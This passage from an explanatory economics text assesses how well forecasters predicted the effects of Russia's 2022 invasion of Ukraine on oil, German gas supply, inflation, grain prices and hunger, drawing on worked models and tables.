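The world grew about 1.2 points less in 2022 than the OECD had forecast in December 2021, which is close to the OECD's estimate of the war's effect, but some of that shortfall had nothing to do with the war. Lockdowns held China's growth to 3 per cent when the OECD had expected 5.1 per cent, and because China produces nearly a fifth of world output, this took about 0.4 points off world growth. The OECD also assumed a larger oil price shock than occurred. Brent averaged about $86 in January 2022, so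 the assumed 33 per cent rise meant about $115 for a year, but the average over the twelve months from March was a little under $100.

The World Bank's forecast that oil would average $100 in 2022 was almost exactly right, but it came out on 26 April, when nearly a third of the year's prices were already known. A no-change forecast, which assumes that oil stays at that day's price of about $105, would have given an average of $104. For 2023, the Bank missed by $10 and the no-change forecast by $23, so the Bank's squared error was 0.19 times as large. The Bank was less successful on gas. It expected commodity prices to stay historically high until the end of 2024, but European gas was cheaper in 2023 than in 2021.

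### Why Russian oil kept flowing

The IEA had good reasons for its warning in March. Sanctions mostly exempted energy, but oil companies, traders, shipowners and banks were voluntarily refusing Russian business, and Russian crude found few buyers even at record discounts. S&P Global (2022) forecast a similar loss, of 2.8 million barrels a day from late April to the end of the year. A loss of 3 million would have been about 3 per cent of world supply. With elasticities adding up to 0.16, that would raise the price by 19 per cent, from $90 before the invasion to about $107. Brent briefly rose far above this on 8 March, then fell back to around $100 within days.

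The IEA first postponed and then reduced the loss of Russian oil supply it had forecast. In April it expected supply to fall by 1.5 million barrels a day that month and by about 3 million from May. In May it postponed the loss of 3 million to July, according to Argus Media's *IEA keeps oil demand forecast for 2022 steady* (2022). By July, Russian output had recovered to within 310,000 barrels a day of its pre-war level. The agency then raised its forecast of Russian output by 300,000 barrels a day for 2022 and 800,000 for 2023, according to Interfax's *IEA raises Russia's 2022 oil output forecast by 300,000 bpd* (2022).

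The IEA was right that Russia would lose customers. According to the agency, shipments to Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea had fallen by nearly 2.2 million barrels a day by July, but total exports were down by only 580,000. Other buyers, mainly India, China and Türkiye, had taken about three-quarters of the displaced oil. In March the IEA had mentioned some Asian interest in the cheaper crude but expected most importers to keep their usual suppliers. The discount, which had looked like evidence that Russia could not sell its oil, attracted the new buyers. Unlike oil trapped behind a closed strait, oil that some refiners refuse can still be sold to others.

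Stock releases also helped hold prices down. IEA members sold nearly 180 million barrels from government reserves between March and August, according to the IEA. That was about 1 million barrels a day, enough to cover the whole Russian loss in April. In September the agency again predicted a large fall in Russian output, this time of 1.9 million barrels a day by February 2023, after the European Union's embargo on Russian oil took effect (S&P Global). In January 2023 Russian output was still within about 0.2 million barrels a day of its pre-war level.

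### The $380 barrel

The most extreme oil forecast of 2022 came from the bank JPMorgan Chase, in a note to clients dated 1 July. The G7 group of large rich economies had just agreed to explore a price cap, under which Western firms could ship Russian oil only if it sold below a set price. JPMorgan's analysts estimated that if Russia retaliated by cutting production by 3 million barrels a day, Brent would rise to $190, and that a cut of 5 million would raise it to $380, according to Fortune (2022). Dawn's *Oil could hit $380 if Russia slashes output over price cap* (2022) reported that the bank called the second case "the most extreme scenario".

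This conditional forecast assumed that buyers would hardly respond to price. With Brent at about $111 and world supply at about 100 million barrels a day, the straight-line rule gives a combined elasticity of 0.04 for the smaller cut and 0.02 for the larger one. The elasticities still differ if the demand line is curved. The last 2 million barrels of the larger cut double the price, so the bank assumed that buyers would find it harder to reduce their use as the shortage grew.

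JPMorgan also thought that Russia could cut 5 million barrels a day without excessive damage to its economy. If its price forecast had been right, Russia could have earned more by doing so, with or without a price cap. Russia exported about 7.5 million barrels a day in 2021, according to BOFIT's *Russia seeks new oil export markets* (2022), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. Those exports would bring in about $830 million a day at $111 a barrel, while the remaining 2.5 million barrels would bring in $950 million at $380. With elasticities adding up to 0.16, the same cut raises the price to only about $146, and revenue falls by more than half. Russia did not make the cut, which is some evidence that the Kremlin did not expect prices to rise as much as JPMorgan forecast, although it may also have feared damaging its wells or losing India and China, its main remaining customers.

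The G7, the European Union and Australia introduced the cap in December 2022 at $60 a barrel. JPMorgan had predicted in its note that a cap of $50 to $60 would probably keep Russian oil flowing, and exports did continue. The cap was close to the discounted price Russia was already getting, so it gave Moscow little reason to retaliate. In February 2023 Russia announced a cut of 500,000 barrels a day, a tenth of the cut in the $380 scenario.

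Brooks (2026), in *Debunking the Latest Oil Price Myths*, writes that the $380 forecasts proved completely wrong and were industry lobbying against the cap. He compares them with the forecasts of $150 or $200 made during the Iran war. "Completely wrong" is too strong, because the $380 price depended on a cut that Russia never made. His evidence of lobbying is the oil industry's general interest in avoiding disruption, but a bank lobbying against the cap would have had little reason to say that a cap of $50 to $60 would work. However, the note also described Russian retaliation as "the most obvious and likely risk" of a cap, and that judgment of probability turned out to be mostly wrong.

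### Germany and Russian gas

Russia could send its oil to new customers by ship, but most of its gas reached Europe through pipelines. Germany bought 55 per cent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas. On 7 March 2022, while politicians argued over whether to stop buying, nine economists published a paper they had written in ten days. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run, compared with continuing to import.

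Chancellor Olaf Scholz responded on a television talk show that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. Studies funded by trade unions and a business association predicted losses of 6 to almost 13 per cent of GDP. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated losses of up to 5.1 per cent, and three IMF studies estimated no more than 3 per cent. The government kept buying the gas, and in May Jörg Kukies, a senior economic official in Scholz's office, said that nobody would ever be able to determine whether the effect was 2 or 10 per cent.

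### How much a lost input costs

The simplest estimate of the damage uses the first-order rule:

percentage fall in output ≈ input's share of spending × percentage of the input lost

Firms buy gas until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so the price roughly equals what the economy loses without that unit. Gas made up about 1 per cent of German spending. By this rule, losing 20 per cent of the gas would reduce output by about 0.2 per cent.

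The rule understates the damage from larger losses because firms cut their least valuable uses of gas first, then more valuable ones. The table applies the one-industry production formula from the previous section to an input with a 1 per cent share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gas falls 20% | Gas falls 25% | Gas falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
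| 0.05 | 2.7% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| 0 | 20% | 25% | 30% |

With an elasticity of zero, nothing can replace gas, so losing a fifth of it leaves a fifth of all workers and machines idle. Many of the German warnings relied on this logic. Without gas there would be no glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicine. Moll and colleagues stress that even slight substitution greatly reduces the loss of output, from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent in the first column. But in the third column, a 30 per cent loss of gas at an elasticity of 0.05 reduces output by 11.3 per cent, which is close to the estimates in the most pessimistic studies.

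Bachmann and colleagues had a way of checking whether such large losses were plausible. If gas is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price, and it takes up a larger share of national spending. That increase shows how hard the gas is to replace, so the formula needs no elasticity or map of the supply chain:

percentage fall in national spending ≈ (gas share before + ½ × rise in gas share) × percentage of gas lost

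The exact version uses logarithms, which turn a 30 per cent loss into 35.7 per cent. In the example, the share quadruples from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, so national spending falls by (1.2 + 1.8) per cent × 0.357, or about 1 per cent. For it to fall by 12 per cent, gas would have to take up about two-thirds of German spending. The approximation is unreliable at that extreme, but it shows that the pessimists' forecasts implied a very strange economy.

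They also used a model of 30 sectors in 40 countries, in which firms could buy gas-intensive goods abroad. The largest loss they calculated was 2.3 per cent. They raised this to 3 per cent as a safety margin because they had left out how falling consumer spending can deepen a recession.

Industry leaders were partly right about their own factories, but the economy as a whole can replace gas even where a single plant cannot. A glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, for example, but a bottling company can buy foreign glass. Germans also use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so a stop in April would have given firms half a year to prepare.

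### The winter of 2022–23

Russia itself cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main gas pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of normal in June 2022, then to about 20 per cent, and stopped it altogether at the end of August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. The cut-off that Bachmann and colleagues had assumed happened about five months later than in their scenario.

German GDP grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germans used 20 per cent less gas than in the same months of 2019 to 2021. Most of the nine economists, with some others, had published a more detailed forecast in August, and Moll and colleagues compare it with what happened:

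| Gas users | Forecast cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small firms | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

The forecast for power stations was wrong because French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydroelectric output, so Europe needed gas to generate electricity. The rest of the missing Russian gas was replaced by gas from Norway and other suppliers, and by liquefied gas unloaded in neighbouring countries.

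If industry had been unable to replace gas at all, its output would have fallen by about 26 per cent. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by almost 20 per cent, but other industries declined only slightly. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its American plants instead. Gas rose from about 1 to 4 per cent of German spending, much as Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. Putting that rise and the 20 per cent cut in gas use into their formula gives a loss of a little over half a per cent. In the one-industry model, the same two figures imply an elasticity of about 0.14. This estimate is rough because many households were still paying old contract prices, but it is well above the 0.05 that makes large losses likely.

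### Objections to the German forecast

Critics have questioned whether Germany's survival of the winter confirms the forecast or shows that the shock was smaller than expected. James Hamilton, in a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, notes that Germany had been passing much of its Russian gas on to other countries. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but exports fell too, so net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Neighbours then used less gas, which left more for Germany. If the forecast was right about the damage from losing 30 per cent of the gas, it should have overestimated the damage from losing 20 per cent.

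Hamilton also argues that the simple version of the model rules out a recession by assumption, because it keeps every worker and machine in use. He found that much of the damage in past oil shocks came from households buying fewer cars and other goods. Moll and colleagues accept that leaving out this effect was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. Two later studies included it, and one estimated a loss of under 3 per cent and the other a loss of up to 3.4 per cent. Including the effect would therefore have raised the forecast loss, but not to near 12 per cent.

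The weather is a weaker objection. NIESR credits a warmer-than-usual winter with lowering gas prices and preventing a severe energy crisis in Europe. Moll and colleagues measured the cold in heating degree days, which add up how far each day's temperature falls below 18°C. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, against about 2,850 expected from the long-term warming trend. The difference accounts for 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germans saved (13 per cent). These figures cover the calendar year, but a monthly breakdown to March 2023 shows that mild weather made a large difference only in October, when storage sites were nearly full anyway. Warm weather may still have lowered prices, as NIESR argues, even if Germany did not need it to avoid running out of gas.

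The timing of the cutoff is harder to dismiss, because Germany kept storing Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany received about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between April and August and finished the winter with 160 terawatt-hours in storage. If Russian supplies had stopped in April, it would still have had 60 terawatt-hours left, a quarter of capacity, assuming the same consumption and other supplies. Consumption would probably have been lower, but prices would have been higher, and Moll and colleagues acknowledge that the economic cost might have been too.

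German policy also gave people a reason to save gas. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, a household saves only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it does not use, even if the market price is 25 cents. The German scheme paid households a fixed sum based on 80 per cent of their past consumption, so each kilowatt-hour saved still cut the bill by 25 cents. The scheme started only in early 2023, so it cannot explain the savings of the previous autumn.

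GDP may also be the wrong measure. A country that spends an extra 3 per cent of its income on imported gas has that much less to spend on everything else, but real GDP does not count this as a loss. Krebs and Weber find in *Can Price Controls be Optimal?* (2024) that real wages in Germany fell more in 2022 than in any other year since the Second World War. They estimate that the energy crisis cost 4 per cent of GDP in one year. This is above the range in *What if?*, but it covers the whole rise in energy prices, whereas Bachmann and colleagues estimated only the extra cost of stopping Russian supplies. In 2022 Krebs had predicted a loss of up to 12 per cent.

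In January 2022, the IMF expected Germany's economy to grow by 3.8 per cent in 2022 and 2.5 per cent in 2023. The economy grew by about 1.9 per cent in 2022 and shrank by 0.3 per cent in 2023, a shortfall of about 2 points in the first year and nearly 5 points over the two years. Even if the gas cut-off caused the whole first-year shortfall, the loss was within the 0.5 to 3 per cent that Bachmann and colleagues forecast. The two-year shortfall is harder to compare with their forecast, because they did not forecast the second year, and higher interest rates and weak export demand also slowed Germany.

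Companies gave a more accurate picture to their investors than to the public. In another comment on the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan analysed transcripts of investor calls by 190 German companies. At the height of the crisis, in the third quarter of 2022, gas supply accounted for 2.2 per cent of all mentions of risk, compared with 7.7 per cent for inflation. In April, a month after Brudermüller's warning, BASF's managers told investors that they could halve gas use without stopping production. Hassan co-founded the company whose software he used, but anyone could have read the BASF statements before the cut-off.

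### The inflation errors

Forecasters predicted inflation less accurately than growth. In March 2022 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a baseline forecast for the euro area and two more pessimistic scenarios, the worse of which included a cut in Russian gas supplies.

| Euro area in 2022 | Baseline | Severe scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3.7% | 2.3% | About 3.5% |
| Inflation | 5.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

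Growth was close to the baseline, while inflation was higher than in the severe scenario. The Bank of England predicted in February that British inflation would peak at about 7.25 per cent in April, but it reached 11.1 per cent in October. In January the IMF had forecast inflation of 3.9 per cent in advanced economies and 5.9 per cent in emerging and developing ones. After the invasion it raised these forecasts to 5.7 and 8.7 per cent, but actual inflation was 7.3 and 9.8 per cent.

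Some of the error came from the energy prices that forecasters assumed. The ECB bases its assumed oil and gas prices on futures, which tend to be lower for later delivery dates during a shortage. In spring 2022, ECB staff replaced the assumed energy prices with the actual ones and found that the wrong price assumptions explained about three-quarters of the recent errors in their inflation forecasts. Their review covers 2021 and the first months of 2022, so it misses the gas price peak of August 2022. It also assumes that energy costs reach consumers at the usual speed, so any error caused by firms raising prices faster than usual is part of the unexplained quarter.

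Oil cannot have been the main cause of the errors in inflation forecasts. The ECB's March forecast assumed about $93 a barrel for 2022, roughly 10 per cent too low. If fuel makes up 5 per cent of household spending and half of a rise in crude reaches the pump, correcting that assumption would have raised the inflation forecast by only about a quarter of a point. NIESR assumed a much higher oil price than the actual one, yet its inflation forecasts were too low by 2.9 points for the euro area, 2.1 for Britain and 0.9 for the United States. This pattern is consistent with gas causing much of the error, because European gas prices rose far more than American ones. Three economies are too few to prove it, and Britain and the euro area also differed in other ways, such as the timing of their energy price controls.

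Inflation was also rising before the war for reasons unrelated to Russia. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, examined the IMF's forecasts from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022. The forecasts were too low on average, and IMF staff revised them too slowly as new data arrived. Koch and Noureldin attribute the errors for core inflation in 2021 to a stronger-than-expected recovery in demand, strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and a shortage of workers. In advanced economies, the errors tended to be larger where governments had announced more pandemic spending, though this result depends on a few large economies. An estimate that the war would add 2 percentage points to inflation could therefore be correct and still give a forecast that was much too low, because the pre-war forecast was already too low.

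The ECB then made a different pattern of errors, overestimating headline inflation for 2023 and underestimating core inflation. In December 2022 it forecast headline inflation of 6.3 per cent, but the outcome was 5.4 per cent, mainly because gas prices fell quickly. It forecast core inflation of 4.2 per cent, and the outcome was 4.9 per cent. Correct energy prices would have lowered the headline forecast, but the ECB still would not have known how long earlier cost increases would keep pushing up other prices.

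## Grain markets from the 2007 price spike to the war in Ukraine

In 2021 Russia and Ukraine supplied about a quarter of the world's wheat exports. Within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and its World Food Programme (WFP) forecast higher grain prices and millions more hungry people. Wheat prices jumped, but by November 2022 they were no higher than a year earlier. Much of what economists know about such spikes comes from 2007–08, when grain prices rose more than in 2022 without a war between major exporters.

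### Thin stocks

Farmers harvest grain once or twice a year and people eat it every day, so somebody always has to store it. After a poor harvest, sales from these stocks make up most of the shortfall. But nobody can borrow grain from next year's harvest, so once stocks run low, consumption has to fall by nearly the whole shortfall.

Suppose the world normally eats 100 tonnes of grain, the harvest comes in 4 tonnes short, and the demand elasticity is 0.1. If storage firms release 3 tonnes, people have to eat only 1 tonne less, and the price rises by 10 per cent. If the silos are nearly empty, the price rises by 40 per cent. After a good harvest, the same firms buy the surplus and stop the price from falling far. Grain prices therefore tend to stay low for years and then spike briefly.

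World stock figures can be misleading because much of the grain is not for sale. In March 2022 three countries held 68 per cent of the world's wheat reserves, according to WFP's *Projected increase in acute food insecurity due to war in Ukraine* (2022). The largest holder, China, exports almost none. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much grain the exporting countries hold.

By early 2008 American wheat stocks were at their lowest in about sixty years, after droughts in Australia and several years in which the world used more wheat than it grew. That helps explain why wheat cost 114 per cent more in 2008 than in 2005. Rice rose by 127 per cent although harvests were good. India restricted exports in October 2007, Vietnam and others followed, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left.

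### How export bans multiply a shock

In a simple example, three exporters, A, B and C, each consume 20 million tonnes of grain a year and sell another 20 million to importing countries, which grow none. World consumption is 120 million tonnes, the demand elasticity is 0.2 everywhere, and there are no stocks. A drought then destroys 6 million tonnes of A's crop, or 5 per cent of world supply. If no government intervenes in trade, the price rises by 25 per cent and every country's consumption falls by 5 per cent.

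Now A's government taxes exports just enough to keep the home price where it was. Its people still eat 20 million tonnes, so the whole loss falls on the other 100 million tonnes of consumption, and the world price rises by 30 per cent. That gives B's government, and then C's, a stronger reason to protect its own consumers.

| Exporters protecting their consumers | Consumption exposed to the world price (million tonnes) | Cut in that consumption | Rise in world price |
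|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 5% | 25% |
| A | 100 | 6% | 30% |
| A and B | 80 | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| A, B and C | 60 | 10% | 50% |

The importers eat 10 per cent less, twice the cut under free trade in the same drought. A ban does more damage than a tax. If A alone stopped all its exports, it would keep 14 million tonnes that its people did not need, the rest of the world would be 20 million short, and the price would double.

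Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, give the general rule. If a fraction *t* of any change in the world price reaches domestic consumers on average, a shock moves the world price 1/*t* times as much as under free trade. In the last row of the table, half of world consumption faces the full change and the other half none, so *t* is 0.5 and the price rise doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. Studies of rice and wheat since 1985 have found similar values of *t*. If *t* fell to 0.15, the multiplier would be 6.7.

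Importers add to the problem when they cut tariffs or subsidise food, because their consumers then have less reason to cut back. If exporters and importers all shield their consumers equally, the world price rises enough to cancel the protection. Martin and Anderson compare this to a stadium crowd standing up for a better view.

They measured the effect in 2005–08 by calculating the ratio of domestic to world prices, weighted by each country's consumption. The ratio fell by 46 per cent for rice and 28 per cent for wheat, and they took these figures as the percentage by which protection had raised world prices. The world price of rice rose by 127 per cent in total, which leaves 55 per cent for all other causes, since 1.46 × 1.55 is about 2.27. Protection's share is 46 out of 101 (46 + 55), or 45 per cent. The same calculation for wheat gives nearly 30 per cent.

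These estimates could be too low or too high. Simple percentages are a poor approximation for changes this large. A 46 per cent fall in the ratio, with domestic prices unchanged, requires the world price to rise 85 per cent, so protection could account for well over half of the rice increase. But the ratio also falls when traders are slow to pass on a higher world price, and that delay is counted as government policy under this method. The data for developing countries after 2004 are weaker than the earlier figures.

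Rich countries protected their wheat consumers less in 2005–08 than in the grain surge of 1972–74. Their ratio fell by 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the earlier episode, while in developing countries it fell by about a third both times. The World Trade Organization limits import tariffs but does not effectively limit export restrictions.

### Food prices and unrest

Governments restrict exports partly because they fear riots. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) proposed a food price threshold above which riots become likely. They compared news reports of food riots since 2004 with the FAO's food price index, a monthly average of international prices for cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy products and sugar. Riots clustered in 2008 and 2011, when the index was above 210. They calculated that the probability of this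 happening by chance was less than one in ten million.

That figure overstates the evidence. Lagi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the riots and then tested it on the same riots. The 2008 riots, more than 60 in 30 countries, took place during a single price peak, so they are closer to one observation than to sixty. When Lagi and colleagues counted all the North African and Middle Eastern protests of 2011 as one event, the probability of a coincidence with high prices rose to just under 6 per cent.

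They also made two forecasts. On 13 December 2010 they warned the American government that food prices could cause political instability, four days before the Tunisian street seller Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire and started the Arab Spring. The warning was a success, though it was general and named no country or date. In 2011 they fitted a curve to the rising trend beneath the price peaks and predicted that the trend would cross the threshold in 2012 or 2013, after which unrest would persist and spread. Instead, food prices fell steeply in 2014 and 2015 and stayed low until late 2020.

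The war in Ukraine was a harder test of the rule. The FAO has since changed the index's base years, so the old threshold of 210 is about 120 on the current scale. The index reached about 160 in March 2022, a third above the threshold. It has been near or above 120 for most of the period since early 2021, and in November 2026 it stood at 132.0, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). Under the rule, unrest around the world should therefore have been growing for more than five years.

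Unrest in 2022 did not reach the scale of 2011. Protesters drove out Sri Lanka's president in July, but the country had run out of foreign currency and had badly damaged its own harvest by banning chemical fertiliser the year before. Egypt, the world's largest wheat importer, had no uprising, and its government kept the price of subsidised bread unchanged. A defender of the rule could reply that American consumer prices had risen by about 30 per cent since 2011, so the 2022 peak was only about 123 in 2011 dollars. The index would then have barely crossed the threshold, making 2022 a weak test of the rule.

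The more basic problem is that consumers pay local prices rather than world prices. If only half of a change in world prices reaches consumers on average, and far less in some countries, bread can be expensive in one capital and cheap in another at the same index value. A World Bank review found only four publications on food-related riots or unrest, including the paper by Lagi and colleagues. High food prices probably make protests more likely, but the evidence does not support a single worldwide price threshold for unrest.

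### The forecasts of March and April 2022

The FAO published its first estimates two weeks into the war, in *The importance of Ukraine and the Russian Federation for global agricultural markets* (2022). Its economists ran a model of world farm markets for the 2022/23 season, which began in July. The moderate case assumed that Russia and Ukraine together would export 10 million tonnes less of both wheat and maize. The severe case assumed 25 million tonnes less of each, nearly half their normal wheat exports. Both cases assumed oil at $100 a barrel instead of $75.

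The FAO economists expected other exporters to replace very little of the loss, only 2 million tonnes of wheat in the moderate case and 9 million in the severe one. They expected this because Canada and the United States had low stocks after poor harvests in 2021, Australia's ports were already working at full capacity, and Argentina was holding back exports to control inflation.

In April, the WFP estimated the war's effect on acute hunger. Its analysts counted the people in 81 countries who could not afford enough calories in 2021, then recounted after raising the cost of their diet in line with expected grain and oil prices. They expected wheat and maize prices to rise by 18 per cent and return to pre-war levels in the second half of 2022 if the war ended within five or six weeks, and to rise by 30 per cent for 2022 as a whole if it went on.

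| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FAO, wheat price in 2022/23 | 8.7 to 21.5% above a baseline close to 2021 prices | Same in November 2022 as a year earlier |
| FAO, maize price in 2022/23 | 8.2 to 19.5% above baseline | 13% higher in November 2022 than a year earlier |
| FAO, Ukrainian crops | 20 to 30% of land unplanted or unharvested | Cereal harvest about 33% below average |
| FAO, chronic hunger | 8 to 13 million more people | Too small to detect in the revised figures |
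| WFP, acute hunger | 33 to 47 million more people, up to 323 million in total | About 345 million by October, from all causes |

FAO's December update, *The Importance of Ukraine and the Russian Federation for Global Agricultural Markets* (2022), gives the outcomes for prices and the Ukrainian harvest. The maize forecast was good. The wheat forecast was too high for November, though wheat had reached a fourteen-year peak in May, before the season began. The FAO was right about the damage to Ukraine's farms but overestimated the fall in exports. In December it expected world wheat trade to shrink by less than 2 million tonnes over the season, compared with 8 million in its moderate scenario and 16 million in its severe one.

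The WFP's error is more unusual. The war continued, but wheat prices roughly followed the scenario in which it ended by May, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted a long war would have chosen the wrong price path.

Fertiliser forecasts were also wrong. The FAO expected higher crude oil and crop prices to raise fertiliser prices 13 per cent above its baseline in 2022/23, but nitrogen fertiliser depends mainly on natural gas. Urea, the most widely traded nitrogen fertiliser, peaked in April 2022 at nearly four times its December 2020 price, and that October nitrogen fertilisers still cost two and a half times their long-run average. The FAO warned that farmers would use less fertiliser and harvests would shrink, but the world cereal harvest of 2023 was a record. Fertiliser prices rose again in 2026 because of the war with Iran.

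### Why wheat prices fell

The best-known explanation is the Black Sea Grain Initiative, the agreement of 22 July 2022 that let ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian ports. By 2 December, ships had carried out 12.7 million tonnes of food, mostly grain and oilseeds. That is about 3 million tonnes a month, or a little over 1 per cent of world cereal use, which is enough to affect prices when demand changes little with price.

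The timing suggests that the deal was not the main cause of the fall in wheat prices. Chicago wheat futures had already fallen back to about their pre-war level in early July 2022, before the signing. Traders may have expected an agreement, since talks were under way, but the northern harvest was also arriving. When Russia left the deal in July 2023, wheat prices jumped for a few days and then kept falling. Ukraine had other routes by then. Its Danube ports had raised their shipments from 55,000 tonnes a month in January 2022 to 1.5 million in August, and Ukraine later opened its own shipping lane along the western coast of the Black Sea.

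Russian exports probably mattered more. The FAO's severe case combined export losses from both countries. But Western sanctions did not cover food, Russian ports stayed open, and Russia harvested a record wheat crop in 2022. Its wheat exports that season rose by more than Ukraine's fell. As with oil, forecasters had overestimated how much of Russia's supply the world would lose.

Harvests elsewhere also helped. Canada recovered from the 2021 drought, and the FAO expected the European Union to export more. High prices had encouraged farmers to plant before the war began. According to the FAO's *Impact of the Ukraine-Russia conflict on global food security and related matters*, wheat cost 31 per cent more in 2021 than in 2020, and the FAO's food price index reached a record in February 2022, 2.2 per cent above its 2011 peak. The WFP noted that the price jump after the invasion was only the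 last part of a climb that began in mid-2020.

Wheat was therefore still expensive when it returned to its pre-war price. A no-change forecast made just before the invasion would have been nearly right for November 2022 but far too low for May. Export restrictions pushed the May peak higher. India banned most wheat exports that month after a heatwave damaged its crop.

### The hunger figures

The WFP deals with two measures of hunger that are easy to confuse. Acute hunger puts lives or livelihoods in immediate danger. Chronic hunger, or undernourishment, means regularly eating too little for a healthy life. The FAO estimates it worldwide.

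Acute hunger rose in 2022 by more than the 33 to 47 million people the WFP had forecast. Global Issues' *World Food Day* (2022) reported the agency's October count as about 345 million people, up from 282 million at the start of the year. The forecast covered only the effect of higher grain and oil prices, while the WFP blamed the increase of 63 million on climate shocks, conflict and economic instability together. The increase therefore does not measure the effect of the war in Ukraine.

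The FAO's forecast of 8 to 13 million more undernourished people is almost impossible to score because the UN's statisticians later revised their whole series of hunger estimates downwards. In July 2022 the UN reported that 425 million people were hungry in Asia in 2021, 278 million in Africa, and 56.5 million in Latin America and the Caribbean (LAist), or about 760 million in total. The 2026 edition of the same report puts the world total for 2022 at about 688 million, calculated from figures in UN News (2026). Comparing the two editions directly would misleadingly show hunger falling by more than 70 million in the year of the invasion.

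The revisions and the remaining uncertainty are both several times larger than the effect that the FAO predicted. The United Nations estimates that 645 million people were hungry in 2025, with a range of 608 to 696 million. It still puts the peak in 2022, which is consistent with some effect from the war, but most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, according to Eco-Business' *UN report*.

The same thing had happened after the earlier price spike. In 2008 the FAO estimated that high prices had pushed 115 million more people into chronic hunger, but its later figures show hunger declining steadily from 2005 to 2015, with no rise in 2007 or 2008. In 2019 the FAO explained that governments had softened the effect of world prices and that families had found ways to cope, though national averages may hide the worst-affected people. Export restrictions helped keep rice cheap in India but made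 it more expensive for importers. The WFP knew this history when it published its 2022 forecast, but argued that families and governments were unlikely to absorb the shock as well as in 2008, because incomes were still depressed after the pandemic and 60 per cent of low-income countries were in or near debt distress.

### Tracing the losses through the food system

Laber, Klimek and colleagues (2022), in *Shock propagation from the Russia-Ukraine conflict on international multilayer food production network*, modelled which countries would lose which foods, something price models like the FAO's reveal little about. Their model covers 125 food products in 192 countries and territories. In each simulated year, every country divides its supply of a product in fixed proportions between eating, exporting, processing and other uses. It sends its exports to the same customers in the same shares as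 in 2013, then processes inputs into new products, such as maize into poultry. Laber and colleagues ran the model for ten years, then again with Ukraine producing no food, and compared the results.

The model's processing step captures losses that do not appear in trade figures. If a country loses 30 per cent of its maize and maize makes up half of its chicken feed, its poultry output falls by about 15 per cent, even if it imported no Ukrainian poultry. In the model, losing Ukrainian maize cuts the supply of poultry in Southern Europe by 15.4 per cent, while losing Ukrainian poultry cuts it by less than 1 per cent.

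If Ukraine lost all its production, Southern Asia would lose 68 per cent of its sunflower oil and Eastern Asia 49 per cent. Northern Europe would lose 39 per cent of its maize. Northern Africa would lose 25 per cent of its wheat, which is more dangerous because wheat provides about 35 per cent of the calories that Egyptians eat.

Laber and colleagues describe this as a worst case that probably overestimates real losses. The model has no prices or reserves, and its countries cannot find new suppliers. Trade in sunflower oil shows how much these omissions matter. In the 2021/22 season, India and China imported much less vegetable oil, as the model would suggest. But the European Union and Türkiye bought more Ukrainian sunflower oil than before, because they were close enough to receive it by land or river. Importers also bought Ukrainian sunflower seed and crushed it themselves, which raised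 Ukraine's seed exports from under 0.2 million to 1.8 million tonnes. The model is useful for identifying which countries depend on each other, but it cannot forecast how they will respond to a shortage.

A scenario study published in 2024 instead used a general equilibrium model in which farmers elsewhere can plant more. It estimated the effects over the two years after the invasion, starting with Ukraine's lost production and trade, then adding sanctions on Russia and lower Russian exports, and finally a 20 per cent rise in energy prices.

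| Rise in world price | Wheat | Other cereals |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's losses | 2% | 4% |
| Added by Russia's losses | 4% | 1% |
| Added by dearer energy | 3 to 4% | 3 to 4% |
| Total | 9.2% | 8.4% |

The researchers concluded that the world would have enough food, because farmers elsewhere would make up much of the loss, but that poor people would find it harder to buy. They measured this as the percentage change in an unskilled farm worker's wage minus the percentage change in cereal prices, which is about equal to the change in how much cereal the wage can buy. In most low- and middle-income countries, that amount fell by between 3 and 7 per cent.

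These small price rises look more realistic than the FAO's severe case, but two of the three causes did not turn out as assumed. Russia exported more wheat instead of less, and oil was cheaper in 2023 than just before the invasion. Because the study used information up to June 2022, its estimate of the shock could be wrong even if its account of how markets adjust is right.

### Import bills after prices recover

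World wheat prices are in dollars, but a family in Cairo pays in Egyptian pounds. The pound fell from about 15.7 to the dollar before the war to about 24.5 in November 2022. At a constant $350, a tonne of wheat therefore went from about 5,500 pounds to nearly 8,600, a rise of 56 per cent. The dollar was strengthening against most currencies, largely because the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. Higher war-risk insurance for ships in the Black Sea also added to the delivered price.

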